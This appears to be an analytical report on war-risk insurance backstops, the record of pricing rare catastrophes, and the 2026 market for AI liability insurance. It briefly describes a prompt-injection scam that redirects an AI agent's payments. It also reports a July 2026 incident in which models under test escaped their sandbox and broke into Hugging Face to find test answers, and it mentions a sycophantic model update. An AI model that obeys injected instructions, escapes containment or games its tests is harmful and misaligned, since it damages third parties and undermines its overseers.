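It is unclear whether any ship has used the facility since May. Traffic recovered during the summer and autumn without the convoy system that the facility depended on, and owners had more private cover to choose from. The consortium that Chubb formed with Lloyd's syndicates in June operates alongside the government facility, according to Cueto (2026), in *Lloyd's, Chubb launch Hormuz war risk cover*, and did not need convoys to begin. By September the conflict had cost marine insurers about $2 billion, according to Sellers (2026), in *Marine insurers count $2bn bill*.

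### Before the crisis or during it

Governments have improvised backstops successfully before, although the Gulf facility's failure to attract ships seems to support arranging them in advance. After September 11, aviation insurers gave seven days' notice that they were cancelling airlines' war cover for injury and property damage on the ground. They offered to reinstate only $50 million of it, far less than many aircraft leases required. Several governments provided the missing cover within days, which kept airlines flying. American airlines continued to buy federal war insurance until 2014.

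| Crisis | Government response | Early result |
|---|---|---|
| London property, 1992–93 | Promised a backstop in December, before the January exclusions | Pool Re paid for a large bomb in April |
| Airlines, September 2001 | Provided cover within days of the cancellation notices | Airlines kept flying |
| American property, 2001–02 | Passed TRIA 14 months after the attacks | Take-up rose from 27 to 58 percent in two years |
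| Gulf shipping, March 2026 | Announced a facility within a week | No ship used it in about two months |

The Gulf facility was among the fastest, so speed does not explain these results. It differed in the obstacle it had to overcome. In 2001, American airspace had reopened and most flights were safe, but leases barred airlines from flying without enough insurance. Government cover removed the only thing keeping many aircraft on the ground. In the Gulf, ships faced missiles and mines, and most owners who were willing to go could find private insurance within weeks. A facility with the same convoy condition would probably have gone unused even if Congress had created it years earlier.

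The DFC took two weeks to add liability cover, and owners did not know who was eligible. A standing programme could have settled both terms before the war. It might also have helped in the first days of March, when some underwriters refused to quote for the strait, provided that it did not depend on convoys. American property owners waited much longer for TRIA, which took 14 months. Their wait is probably the best evidence that delay can cause economic damage, although the size of that damage is uncertain.

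A government also has a weaker bargaining position in a crisis. It can't build up reserves for an event that has already begun, and it faces pressure to keep the price low. Pool Re accumulated £7 billion because it collected premiums over three decades of mostly quiet years. Starting early gives a government the chance to charge for its guarantee, but the insurers and property owners who benefit have an incentive to oppose a fee. Under TRIA, the US government has collected nothing for its guarantee in more than two decades, despite four renewals.

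## How accurate prices for rare catastrophes have been

An insurer can lose money on a policy that it priced correctly. The price of catastrophe cover is correct if it is enough to pay for the expected loss, the cost of capital and expenses, based on what the insurer could have known when it sold the policy. Nobody can observe an expected loss directly, so checking a price afterwards requires indirect tests.

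### Three tests of a price

Suppose an insurer covers 100 chemical plants for $100 million each. Half have a 0.1 percent chance of a total loss each year and half have a 0.3 percent chance, so the average expected loss is $200,000 per plant a year. This example leaves out expenses and the cost of capital.

The first test is solvency, meaning that the insurer can pay its claims year after year. If it charges every plant $1 million, it collects $100 million a year against expected losses of $20 million. It will probably stay solvent, but its customers pay five times their expected loss.

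The second test is whether premiums match expected losses across the whole class of policies. A price of $200,000 a plant meets this test exactly, but a total loss in the first year will still bankrupt an insurer with only $50 million of capital.

The third test is whether the insurer charges more for more dangerous plants. A uniform price of $200,000 fails this test because the safer plants should pay $100,000 and the others $300,000. This test matters most for safety, as Michigan's switch to risk-based premiums for fuel tanks showed.

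### What a low loss ratio can hide

Analysts usually judge accuracy by the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. Trout says the usual target is 40 to 60 percent, and treats a ratio above 90 percent as a sign of underpricing or unexpectedly high claims, and a ratio below 40 percent as a sign of overpricing.

Those thresholds work for car insurance but can mislead for catastrophes. An insurer might collect $100 million a year in premiums and pay $50 million in routine claims. If its policies also carry a 1 percent chance each year of a disaster that costs it $5 billion, that adds $50 million a year to its expected claims. Its expected loss ratio is then 100 percent, which leaves nothing for expenses or capital. Yet in 99 years out of 100 the insurer will report a ratio of 50 percent, in the middle of the target range. The chance that it reports 50 percent for 20 years in a row is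 82 percent.

### Reactor accidents before and after Three Mile Island

Trout's most striking evidence that insurers can price rare disasters comes from nuclear power, though the original documents support a weaker conclusion than Trout's. By Trout's account, a 1981 study showed that premiums implied serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). A government report had estimated once in 20,000, and a 1992 review of actual events showed that the insurers had been closer.

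In the 1981 study, Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, set out to price cover for the cost of closing and cleaning up a reactor after an accident. They worked backwards from existing premiums with this formula:

P = R × F × (1 − N) / (S × A)

P is the yearly probability of a large accident, R the premium for one reactor, F the share of all losses that comes from large accidents, N the share of the premium that goes to expenses, and S the insurer's payment. A corrects for investment income, refunds and similar items.

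For property cover from American Nuclear Insurers, the lowest premium was $1 million and the limit was $300 million. Expenses took 30 percent of the premium, and large accidents accounted for 75 percent of losses. Before the correction, P is therefore $1 million × 0.75 × 0.7 / $300 million, or one in 571. The highest premium, $1.75 million, gives one in 327. After correcting these figures and doing a similar calculation for liability cover, Chernick and colleagues estimated P at about one in 400, with extremes of one in 750 and one in 200. Premiums at two mutuals gave much wider ranges, because those insurers could bill their members again after an accident.

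The accident in this calculation is one that would use up a reactor's property cover or lead to at least $25 million or so in liability claims, which is not the same as core damage. The figure of one in 20,000 is for a melted core and comes from the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as the Rasmussen report. According to that report, a melted core would most likely cause less than $1 million of property damage outside the plant. An accident could also ruin a reactor without melting its core. Chernick and colleagues themselves wrote that the two sets of results were "not strictly comparable".

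A bigger problem is that the premiums date from 1981, two years after the accident at Three Mile Island, and F was calculated partly from losses in that accident. Chernick and colleagues counted one accident of the relevant kind in 416 reactor-years at large American reactors. An insurer could have arrived at one in 400 by dividing accidents by reactor-years, so the figure is weak evidence of insurers' foresight.

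*Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (Wood, 1981) provides a fairer test because it uses premiums from before the accident. Herbert Denenberg, a former Pennsylvania insurance commissioner, presented those premiums in 1973 at a licensing hearing for Three Mile Island. Claims from the accident were settled for $25 million. Insurers charged $1,625 per $1 million of cover for the layer containing that amount, and 58 percent of the premium was available for claims. That implies one such accident in about 1,060 reactor-years.

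American reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years when the accident happened, so the insurers' implied frequency was about half the observed one. The Rasmussen report implied one accident of that size in 33,000 reactor-years. The chance of at least one such accident in 500 reactor-years was 38 percent at the insurers' implied frequency and 1.5 percent at the Rasmussen report's.

A single accident is weak evidence, but it clearly favours the insurers. They may still have underestimated the danger by more than a factor of two, because part of every premium pays for capital rather than claims. Wood's figures show how much this can distort accident probabilities inferred from premiums. The price per $1 million of cover fell until cover reached $40 million, then stayed at $1,000. The general manager of the nuclear pools said no company would tie up its resources for less. Denenberg's best-known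 estimate, one accident in 1,700 reactor-years, came from this minimum price, so it may reflect the return investors wanted more than the risk underwriters saw in reactors.

*Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor 1992) examined precursors, events that could have led to core damage, and estimated how close each had come. Serious precursors became much rarer after the 1970s. But Taylor warned of large uncertainties about the absolute level of risk and did not mention insurers or premiums, so the review does not settle the matter. An earlier NRC review, which covered events from 1969 to 1979, is more useful to Trout's argument. It put severe core damage at between one in 590 and one in 220 reactor-years. That range includes one in 400, but it too rests partly on Three Mile Island, and the NRC later recalled that the result was controversial because it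 was so high.

A longer record suggests that core damage is rarer than one accident in 400 reactor-years. By about 2015, according to the NRC, American light-water reactors had run for some 3,840 reactor-years with one core-damage accident. A rate of one in 400 would have produced nearly ten, with a chance below one in 1,000 of seeing at most one. At one in 20,000, the chance of at least one accident would be about 17 percent. The NRC cautions against treating all these reactors as alike, because operators made major safety improvements over the years. Insurers therefore seem to have judged the risk of 1970s reactors more accurately than the government did, but a core-damage rate of one in 400 would be far too high for later reactors.

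None of this tests whether insurers ranked reactors correctly. In 1981 liability premiums ranged from $273,000 to $750,000 a reactor, but Chernick and colleagues attributed the differences mainly to the reactor's size and the people and property nearby, which determine how much harm an accident would do. The pool's engineering ratings do assess how carefully the operator runs the plant, but the only evidence for them is that they correlate with other inspectors' scores. Precursors might allow a better test, because Taylor's less serious ones kept occurring at a fairly steady rate and there could eventually be enough of them to compare with each plant's rating.

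### Cyber insurance since 2017

In 2017, the year of the NotPetya and WannaCry attacks, American cyber insurers had a loss ratio of 32.4 percent, lower than in earlier years. Trout concludes that insurers had successfully priced in major incidents, but by Trout's own thresholds a ratio that low suggests overpricing.

The loss ratio for cyber policies also leaves out much of the damage, because it excludes cyber losses claimed on property policies. Trout puts insured losses from NotPetya at $3 billion, and Merck, which lost about $1.4 billion, claimed on property policies. Insurers who sold cyber cover by name had a good year, while some property insurers faced a large cyber loss and years of litigation.

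Surplus-lines insurers, which write many of the largest and most complex cyber policies, also did reasonably well. From 2015 to 2017, only about 5 percent of them had loss ratios above 100 percent. Even those ratios rarely exceeded 130 percent, and the insurers typically recovered within a year or two. This is good evidence that they were solvent but weaker evidence that they forecast losses accurately, because cyber insurers can raise their prices at each renewal, much as marine war insurers do within days.

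Cyber insurers' loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 as ransomware claims grew, and they quickly raised premiums. Trout blames the pandemic, because employees suddenly worked from home on poorly protected systems and criminals exploited people's fear and their reliance on official announcements that were easy to fake. On this view, insurers had failed to foresee a pandemic rather than mispriced cyberattacks.

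Another possible cause is that insurers at first paid ransoms without question, as Shortland described. If this explains much of the increase, insurers underpriced a risk they knew well and had helped to create. Trout points out that loss ratios and premiums have since returned to pre-pandemic levels. But insurers had also raised prices and made cover conditional on precautions such as multi-factor authentication, so the ratios could have recovered under either explanation.

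Insurers have not yet faced the kind of cyber catastrophe that worries them most. The failure of CrowdStrike's security software in 2024 cost them between $400 million and $1.5 billion and did not lead to large premium increases. In 2023 the cyber insurer Coalition estimated a one-in-250-year loss for the United States at $30 billion, ten times the insured cost of NotPetya. At that frequency, the chance of a decade without a loss that large is 96 percent. An insurer that charged nothing for such a loss would therefore probably have had the same results so far.

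### COVID-19 in life and business insurance

Life insurers had prepared for a pandemic using records of past epidemics and models of how diseases spread. The European Union's Solvency II rules also required them to hold capital against a wave of extra deaths. Trout reports that they came through COVID-19 fairly well.

Business interruption insurance replaces income that a firm loses when it cannot operate. Insurers who sold it suffered heavy losses during the Covid-19 pandemic because they had not foreseen long lockdowns and disrupted supply chains. Many also thought their policies excluded pandemics, until courts ruled against them.

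Better modelling explains part of the difference, but the share of policyholders who claim at once also matters. Suppose a pandemic causes three extra deaths for every 1,000 people. An insurer with 10,000 life policies receives 30 extra claims. If the same pandemic closes every restaurant in the country, an insurer that covers 10,000 restaurants could receive 10,000 claims. Even an insurer that had predicted the lockdowns perfectly would have struggled to find enough capital to cover them.

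Life insurers were also fortunate that COVID-19 mainly killed older people, who tend to have less life insurance than working parents. The 1918 influenza killed many young adults, and a similar pandemic today would test life insurers' prices more severely.

### Recognised and unrecognised risks

Trout concludes that insurers competently price "known unknowns", risks they recognise but cannot measure precisely, such as reactor accidents, but fail on "unknown unknowns", risks they have not considered, such as the effect of a pandemic on cyber claims.

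Anyone who knows the outcome can label a risk recognised or unrecognised to fit it. American insurers knew about terrorism before September 11, 2001, because a bomb had damaged the World Trade Center in 1993, but Trout counts the 2001 attacks as unrecognised because of their scale. Three Mile Island was also unrecognised if it is described that narrowly. *A Note on the Rasmussen Report*, published in Resources, says the study seems not to have considered parts of the accident, especially the hydrogen bubble that formed in the reactor. Yet Trout treats reactor accidents as a recognised risk that insurers priced well.

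A fairer method is to classify each risk by what insurers had done about it beforehand.

| Risk | What insurers had done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor accident, 1979 | Charged for it, up to a limit | Premiums implied about half the observed frequency |
| Malware in cyber policies, 2017 | Charged for it, with exclusions and limits | Loss ratio of 32.4 percent |
| Malware in property policies, 2017 | Relied on old war exclusions | Large claims and long litigation |
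| Ransomware, 2020–21 | Charged for it | Sharp rise in loss ratios |
| Pandemic deaths | Modelled them and held capital | Manageable losses |
| Pandemic closures | Often believed they had excluded them | Heavy losses |
| Terrorism in the United States, 2001 | Mostly charged nothing | $32.5 billion in insured losses |

Insurers generally did better when they had named a risk and charged for it. This claim is narrower than Trout's, and partly true by definition, since a price of zero is always too low. Ransomware is a possible exception. The business interruption insurers do not fit Trout's categories well either, because those who thought they had excluded pandemics must have considered the risk and made their mistake in the policy wording.

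The choice of cases also favours insurers, because nuclear, cyber and terrorism cover are all still on sale and insurers have had years to correct their prices. A fuller list would include the New York fire insurers that failed after 1835 and the Lloyd's syndicates that lost billions around 1990 by reinsuring one another. Both groups covered familiar dangers but underestimated how many claims one event could cause.

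Policy limits make the remaining record look even better. Once the damage from an accident exceeds a policy's limit, the insurer pays the same amount whether the total is $1 billion or $100 billion. It has to estimate accurately how often such accidents happen, but not how bad they can be. Trout notes that the American nuclear pool has kept a growing share of its risk instead of passing it to reinsurers, which suggests confidence in its prices. But the most it will pay for an accident has barely risen since 1957, after adjusting for inflation.

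## Insurance for AI losses in 2026

Insurers' record is better for risks they name and charge for, but in 2026 most policies still did not mention AI. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in ordinary cyber, professional and general liability policies, whose premiums do not account for it. An agent is an AI system that takes a general instruction, plans the steps and carries them out with little or no supervision. The report has 37 authors, including insurers, brokers and researchers from the frontier AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI.

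### Three kinds of buyer

Suppose a bookkeeping firm uses an AI agent to pay its clients' bills. A software company built the agent, which runs on a frontier developer's model. All three may need insurance, but for different losses. The bookkeeping firm may have to compensate a client, and the agent could also damage the firm's own records. The software company could face claims from every firm that bought the agent. The developer's exposure is wider, because thousands of companies rely on a few models.

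Contracts leave much of the loss from a faulty AI model with the businesses that use it. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from CSIS, a Washington think tank. If a software company pays OpenAI $400,000 a year and a faulty model costs it $3 million, it can recover at most $400,000 from OpenAI. Other developers offer similar terms. The main exception is intellectual property, where several large developers promise to reimburse customers who are sued.

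These caps bind only the customer. A stranger whom the model harms has signed nothing and can sue the developer for the full damage.

### One loss and three policies

Suppose a scammer emails the bookkeeping firm an invoice containing a hidden instruction for the agent to change a supplier's bank details. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The agent sends $3 million of a client's money to the scammer, and the client sues the firm.

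| Policy | Why it might pay | Why the insurer might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | The firm's operations harmed somebody else | The client lost money, and the policy covers mainly injury and physical damage |
| Professional liability | The firm did its professional work carelessly | The policy has an AI exclusion, or the insurer blames the software rather than the firm's work |
| Cyber | An outsider manipulated the firm's computer system | The scammer sent an ordinary email and never broke in |

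The professional policy is the most likely to pay. The cyber claim could depend on whether prompt injection counts as unauthorised access to a computer system, which Leung and colleagues give as an example of contested wording. It may also depend on how the policy defines a "user". CSIS warns that if a user has to be an employee or contractor, the insurer may not cover what an agent does on its own.

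If the agent had instead controlled a client's cold store and let $3 million of food spoil, the general liability policy would be the natural one to pay, because the client would have lost physical goods.

Leung and colleagues tried to map these overlaps across the market by comparing 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They recorded whether each product named the threat, excluded it or left coverage unclear. They found that insurers sort AI risks by type, with some covering poor performance and others covering copyright or deepfakes. They worked mainly from public statements and counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, so actual contracts probably cover less.

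A company with several policies may still find that none of them pays for an AI loss. The law firm Fenwick calls this "gap risk" in *The End of 'Silent AI'?* and attributes it to insurers narrowing each kind of policy independently. CSIS illustrates the problem with a grid from the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, that pairs 14 AI risks with eight kinds of corporate policy. Cover is available for 13 of the 112 combinations, limited for nine and excluded for 90.

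That count makes the gap look larger than it is. If exactly one kind of policy covered each of the 14 risks in full, 98 combinations would still be exclusions. A buyer needs to know whether any policy covers a given risk, and for some of the 14, none does.

### Silent cover and the forms that remove it

When a policy neither names nor excludes AI, its cover for AI losses is "silent", and the policyholder may not be able to rely on it. Meta's policies were similarly silent on the risk of claims that its social media had addicted users, CSIS notes, and Meta learned only in court whether its insurers had to defend it. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of them had no duty to defend it against thousands of such claims.

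Insurers also know little about the AI risks they have silently covered. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025 and concluded that underwriters collected little data on how customers use AI. Trout and colleagues cite two other surveys. In one, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters considered their customers' AI risk management adequate. In the other, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Because these two surveys asked different people different questions, they are only weak evidence that underwriters are too optimistic.

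One error can also produce many claims. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes an AI vision system that inspects goods on a production line. If it is badly calibrated, it can pass an entire defective run before anyone notices, and the manufacturer then faces thousands of identical claims.

Insurers dealt with silent cover for cyberattacks by adding exclusions and selling separate cyber policies, and they have begun to do the same with AI. Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional forms in January 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

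| Form | Policy or part it changes | Harm it excludes when generative AI is involved |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation and some copyright claims. A company that uses a chatbot only to write advertisements would lose that cover under either of the first two forms. Under CG 40 48, a company would keep its cover if an AI agent let a client's food spoil.

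The forms apply to generative AI, which CG 40 47 defines as a system that learns from data and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. An agent built on a language model clearly qualifies. The vision system is harder to classify, because it only marks each item "pass" or "fail". If a court treated that mark as a response, the exclusion would apply to much older and simpler software than the word "generative" suggests.

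The insurer W.R. Berkley has gone further with an exclusion it calls "absolute", for policies that cover directors and officers, professional errors and the managers of benefit plans. It removes cover for claims over the use or development of AI, over a company's AI procedures, and over its failure to detect AI-generated content from others. A consultant who never used AI could lose cover by unknowingly relying on a supplier's AI-written report.

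### How far "arising out of" reaches

The ISO forms exclude injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. Many American courts interpret this phrase as requiring only some causal connection, a looser test than the proximate cause test that decided the dispute over aircraft in Russia. But courts also read exclusions narrowly, as they did in Merck's case, so the outcome may differ from state to state.

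Suppose a manufacturer asks a chatbot to draft the manual for a ladder. The draft omits a warning, the engineer who edits it doesn't notice, and a customer falls and wins $2 million. Under the looser test, the injury arose out of generative AI and the insurer owes nothing. A court that looked for the dominant cause could decide it was the engineer's mistake, and the insurer would owe the $2 million.

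Berkley's exclusion also applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS objects that a claimant's lawyer could remove a defendant's cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint. That could happen, but claimants usually want an insurer to pay them, so once the exclusion is common, their lawyers will have a reason to leave AI out where they can. That will be harder when AI is the whole basis of the claim.

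Courts have not yet decided a leading case on how to read any of these exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that the first major fights would probably concern professional and directors' policies. Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

### From a filing to a refused claim

More than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. The news outlet The Information reported in April that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of these requests. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* adds that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the applicants, and that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland had approved the most requests.

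These figures count permissions to use a form. An admitted insurer generally has to file its wording with each state before using it, so one company that wants three forms in 50 states makes 150 requests. The company can then attach a form to every policy, a few risky ones or none. AIG filed for an exclusion but said it had no plans to use it.

An AI exclusion affects a customer only once the insurer adds it to their policy, usually at renewal, and costs them money only if the insurer uses it to refuse a claim. Some exclusions took effect in January 2026, but nobody has published a count of the policies that contain one. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

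The filings could also understate the change, because surplus-lines insurers can add AI exclusions without appearing in these figures.

### Policies that name AI

A few insurers and specialist agencies sell affirmative cover, in which the policy names AI risks and the insurer charges a premium for them. The conditions for a payout vary between policies.

| Seller | What triggers payment |
|---|---|
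| Munich Re | An AI tool's accuracy or error rate is worse than the policy promises |
| Armilla | AI underperforms, invents information or breaks regulations |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | An insured company's AI agent causes a loss |
| Testudo | Somebody makes a legal claim over the company's generative AI during the policy period |
| CFC | The company has a loss under one of seven existing kinds of policy, which now cover AI expressly |

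Munich Re, which has sold its product since 2018, tests the tool and agrees on a target with the customer. For example, a lender might use AI to read mortgage applications. If the tool makes 200 mistakes in a test on 10,000 applications, its error rate is about 2 percent, give or take 0.3 points. Suppose the insurer guarantees an error rate of no more than 3 percent, but the tool makes mistakes in 5 percent of the next 100,000 applications. At $500 for each of the 2,000 excess mistakes, the insurer would owe $1 million.

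This kind of AI risk is closer to house fires than to war. Mistakes are frequent enough to count, and the insurer can produce its own data by testing the tool before setting a price. The test becomes less reliable if applications later change, a problem known as model drift.

The same test shows very little about rare disasters. If none of the 10,000 trials produces a catastrophic failure, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate upper bound of 0.03 percent on the rate of such failures. A tool that companies use a million times a year could therefore fail catastrophically 300 times without contradicting the test.

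AIUC, where Trout works, tests for safety more directly. It requires customers to be certified against its own standard for AI agents, with outside evaluations every quarter. Insurers attach similar conditions to kidnap and nuclear cover. AIUC has not published claims data that would show whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

Testudo's policies are "claims-made", meaning that the policy in force when somebody makes a claim covers it. If an AI agent makes a mistake in 2026 and the victim sues in 2029, the 2029 policy pays. Testudo can therefore reprice as lawsuits increase, much as marine insurers do when ships come under attack. The customer bears the risk that cover will be expensive or unavailable by 2029.

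Armilla, backed by Lloyd's syndicates, offers limits of up to $25 million, and AIUC up to $50 million. Either limit would be plenty for the bookkeeping firm but far too little for a frontier developer. Many smaller users also have trouble finding a suitable product. AXA XL's AI extension to its cyber policy, for instance, covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative AI but not those that only use a service such as ChatGPT. An underwriter can more easily inspect a model the customer controls than one the customer rents.

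In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 90 percent said they wanted cover for generative AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more in premiums for it. An extra 10 percent on a $50,000 premium is $5,000. If 60 percent of that were available for claims, it would cover one $1 million loss every 333 years. Insurers may well want to charge more than $5,000 for a risk they cannot yet measure.

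### What frontier developers have bought

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, but a person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers did not yet have enough capacity for AI model providers.

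In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit, the largest copyright settlement in history according to EconoFact. Semafor reported that some of the money would come from Anthropic's own funds. Even if the higher figure for OpenAI's coverage is right and the policy covers copyright, it would pay only a fifth of such a settlement.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers that they would own. A captive can help a company buy reinsurance, but it does not spread the loss by itself. If a developer put $500 million into one and then lost a $2 billion lawsuit, it would still have to find the other $1.5 billion. Anthropic has also advertised for a head of insurance to build its insurance function "from the ground up".

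On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026) to register its first sale of shares to the public. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that the company warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the filing also says that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic acknowledges that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026).

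Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence of an insurance shortage, because Anthropic knows its own policy limits and Aon has described the same shortage. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the filing also discloses uncapped promises to reimburse other parties. These promises add to what the company might owe beyond its insurance.

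Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Another $1.5 billion settlement would equal about 9 percent of that revenue, so the company could probably survive one without insurance. A court award of $100 billion would be about six times its half-year revenue, and victims might have to share whatever the company had left.

### Who is liable and who must insure

In the United States, people harmed by an AI system rely mostly on general law. They can sue for negligence, a defective product or breach of contract, and authors can sue for copyright infringement. Courts have not settled when a model counts as a product, which matters because a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless.

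British law mostly treats AI as a service or digital content, so victims usually have to prove negligence. The European Union withdrew a planned directive on AI liability in 2025, but it had already revised its product liability rules in 2024 to include software and AI. The revised rules apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Andrea Bertolini, a law professor quoted by CSIS, expects the revised rules to change little because they keep the limits that made the old ones ineffective.

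An incident in July 2026 shows how uncertain a developer's liability can be. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sealed environment when the models escaped to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looking for the answers to the test. The two companies had no contract, so OpenAI's liability had no contractual cap and Hugging Face had no contractual right to compensation. Hugging Face asked for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed by the time CSIS published its report.

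No major law in force appears to require frontier developers to carry liability insurance for the harm their models cause. The EU's AI Act sets safety duties and fines, and newer American state laws focus on safety plans, incident reports and audits. Other insurance laws can still apply to some uses of AI. For example, almost every American state requires car owners to have liability insurance, whether a person or a computer is driving. Customers also often require suppliers to carry insurance.

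### Prudent clarification or a brake on adoption

Insurers can defend the exclusions as a way to find out what risks they are covering. A customer who knows that a policy excludes AI can at least look for another one before a loss. Lam argues that an underwriter who cannot exclude AI might refuse to insure the customer at all. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about AI's insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that insurers are already paying some AI claims under existing policies, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyber risk.

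Insurers also have reason to be cautious about legal costs. American lawsuits over generative AI rose by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025, according to Testudo. CSIS adds that losses have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars, for a chatbot's wrong answer about an Air Canada fare, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright settlement. But those two cases have little in common except AI, and an insurer that priced customer-service errors separately from copyright claims would face a much narrower range of losses in each category.

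CSIS fears that broad exclusions will slow AI adoption, because many businesses avoid what they cannot insure. As an example, it cites the Strait of Hormuz, where it says the withdrawal of war cover made passage too risky for shipowners. But hull cover remained in place there, and the danger itself kept most ships away. The research was sponsored by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes one of the remedies in the CSIS report.

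The evidence on AI has a similar weakness. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60 percent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors and malfunctions, but they might have done so even with full insurance. Corporate spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300 percent in 2025, but most policies that year still neither explicitly covered nor excluded AI losses, so the figure does not show what will happen once exclusions are common.

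The effect will probably differ by buyer. A bank that develops its own AI can show an underwriter how it works and may replace $25 million of lost cover with a specialist policy. A small firm that rents a chatbot has less to show an underwriter and fewer products to choose from. If its insurer adds CG 40 47 at the next renewal, the firm may have to use AI uninsured, stop using it for risky work or switch to an insurer that leaves the exclusion out. McMullin expects some insurers to compete by omitting the exclusion, because customers who use AI everywhere will dislike a policy that excludes it.

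## Whether war-risk and terrorism methods fit frontier AI

The shortage of AI cover in 2026 need not last. Insurers also lack long loss records for war and terrorism, yet they price and sell cover against both. This suggests, by analogy, that they can price AI risk too, because the methods they use for war are also available for AI.

Insurers can cover war and terrorism only because of arrangements such as fast repricing and government risk-sharing. Marine underwriters can reprice within days, but American terrorism insurers could not, and after September 11 most of them excluded the risk until the government agreed to share it. The case for insuring frontier AI in the same way therefore depends on whether these arrangements would work for AI.

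Whether war-risk and terrorism methods fit also depends on which AI risk an insurer is considering. They matter most for catastrophic losses, such as those from a frontier model helping someone shut down a power grid. They matter less for common and fairly cheap mistakes, such as a bookkeeping agent paying the wrong supplier.

### Repricing when the danger rises

Short notice works for ships because owners hear of new dangers within hours, can usually stay in port, and know at once when a missile has hit.

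An AI model that runs on its developer's own computers is similar in one respect, because the developer can withdraw it. Trout and colleagues recount that in 2025 OpenAI changed its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after users found that the model flattered them and reinforced delusions. A developer with this control could respond to a higher premium by withdrawing the model to end the exposure.

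Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone can run a copy. Suppose a developer does this in January, and in June researchers discover that the model can help people make a dangerous pathogen. The insurer could cancel or charge ten times as much, but the developer could not recall the copies, just as a shipowner cannot move a ship already trapped in the Gulf. The higher price would change who pays for a disaster without making one less likely.

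Liability claims can also arrive years after the harm. For example, an AI coding agent could leave a security flaw in a company's software in 2027 that thieves exploit that year, and the company might not discover the theft and sue until 2030. Under an "occurrence" policy, which covers harm that happens during the policy period, the 2027 insurer would owe the money even if it cancelled the policy in 2028. A claims-made policy like Testudo's would free the 2027 insurer from paying but leave the developer unsure for years about its cover, whereas a shipowner faces that uncertainty one voyage at a time.

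Trout and colleagues expect AI claims to emerge faster than asbestos claims did, because developers rebuild much of the technology every few months and fix flaws along the way. That is plausible for the models themselves, but software written by a model can stay in use long after the developer retires that model.

Courts can also increase what insurers owe for harm that has already happened. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s. An appeals ruling that widened developers' liability could increase the cost of every open claim, and insurers could not retroactively charge more for those policies.

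### Limits by provider instead of place

Terrorism insurers can contain their losses by limiting their cover in each city, because a bomb damages only a few streets. Limits by location don't give the same protection against a faulty AI model. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments. A fault at one of these companies could therefore affect thousands of policyholders at once, wherever they are.

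An insurer could set limits by provider instead. If it has 1,000 customers with AI policies of $5 million each, and 800 of those customers are split evenly among the three providers, about 267 depend on each one. If a fault at one provider caused a full loss for all of its customers, it would cost the insurer about $1.3 billion. To keep that loss to $200 million, the insurer would have to limit cover for such faults to $750,000 per customer.

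The insurer must first know which model each customer uses. CSIS reports that insurers cannot see this. Unlike a building's location, the model can also change during the year without the customer noticing if a software supplier switches providers.

The danger is smaller because each provider runs several models that tend to fail in different ways, and most software companies keep a rival provider's model ready as a backup. A backup helps more when a model goes offline, which everyone notices, than when it keeps running and gives plausible wrong answers.

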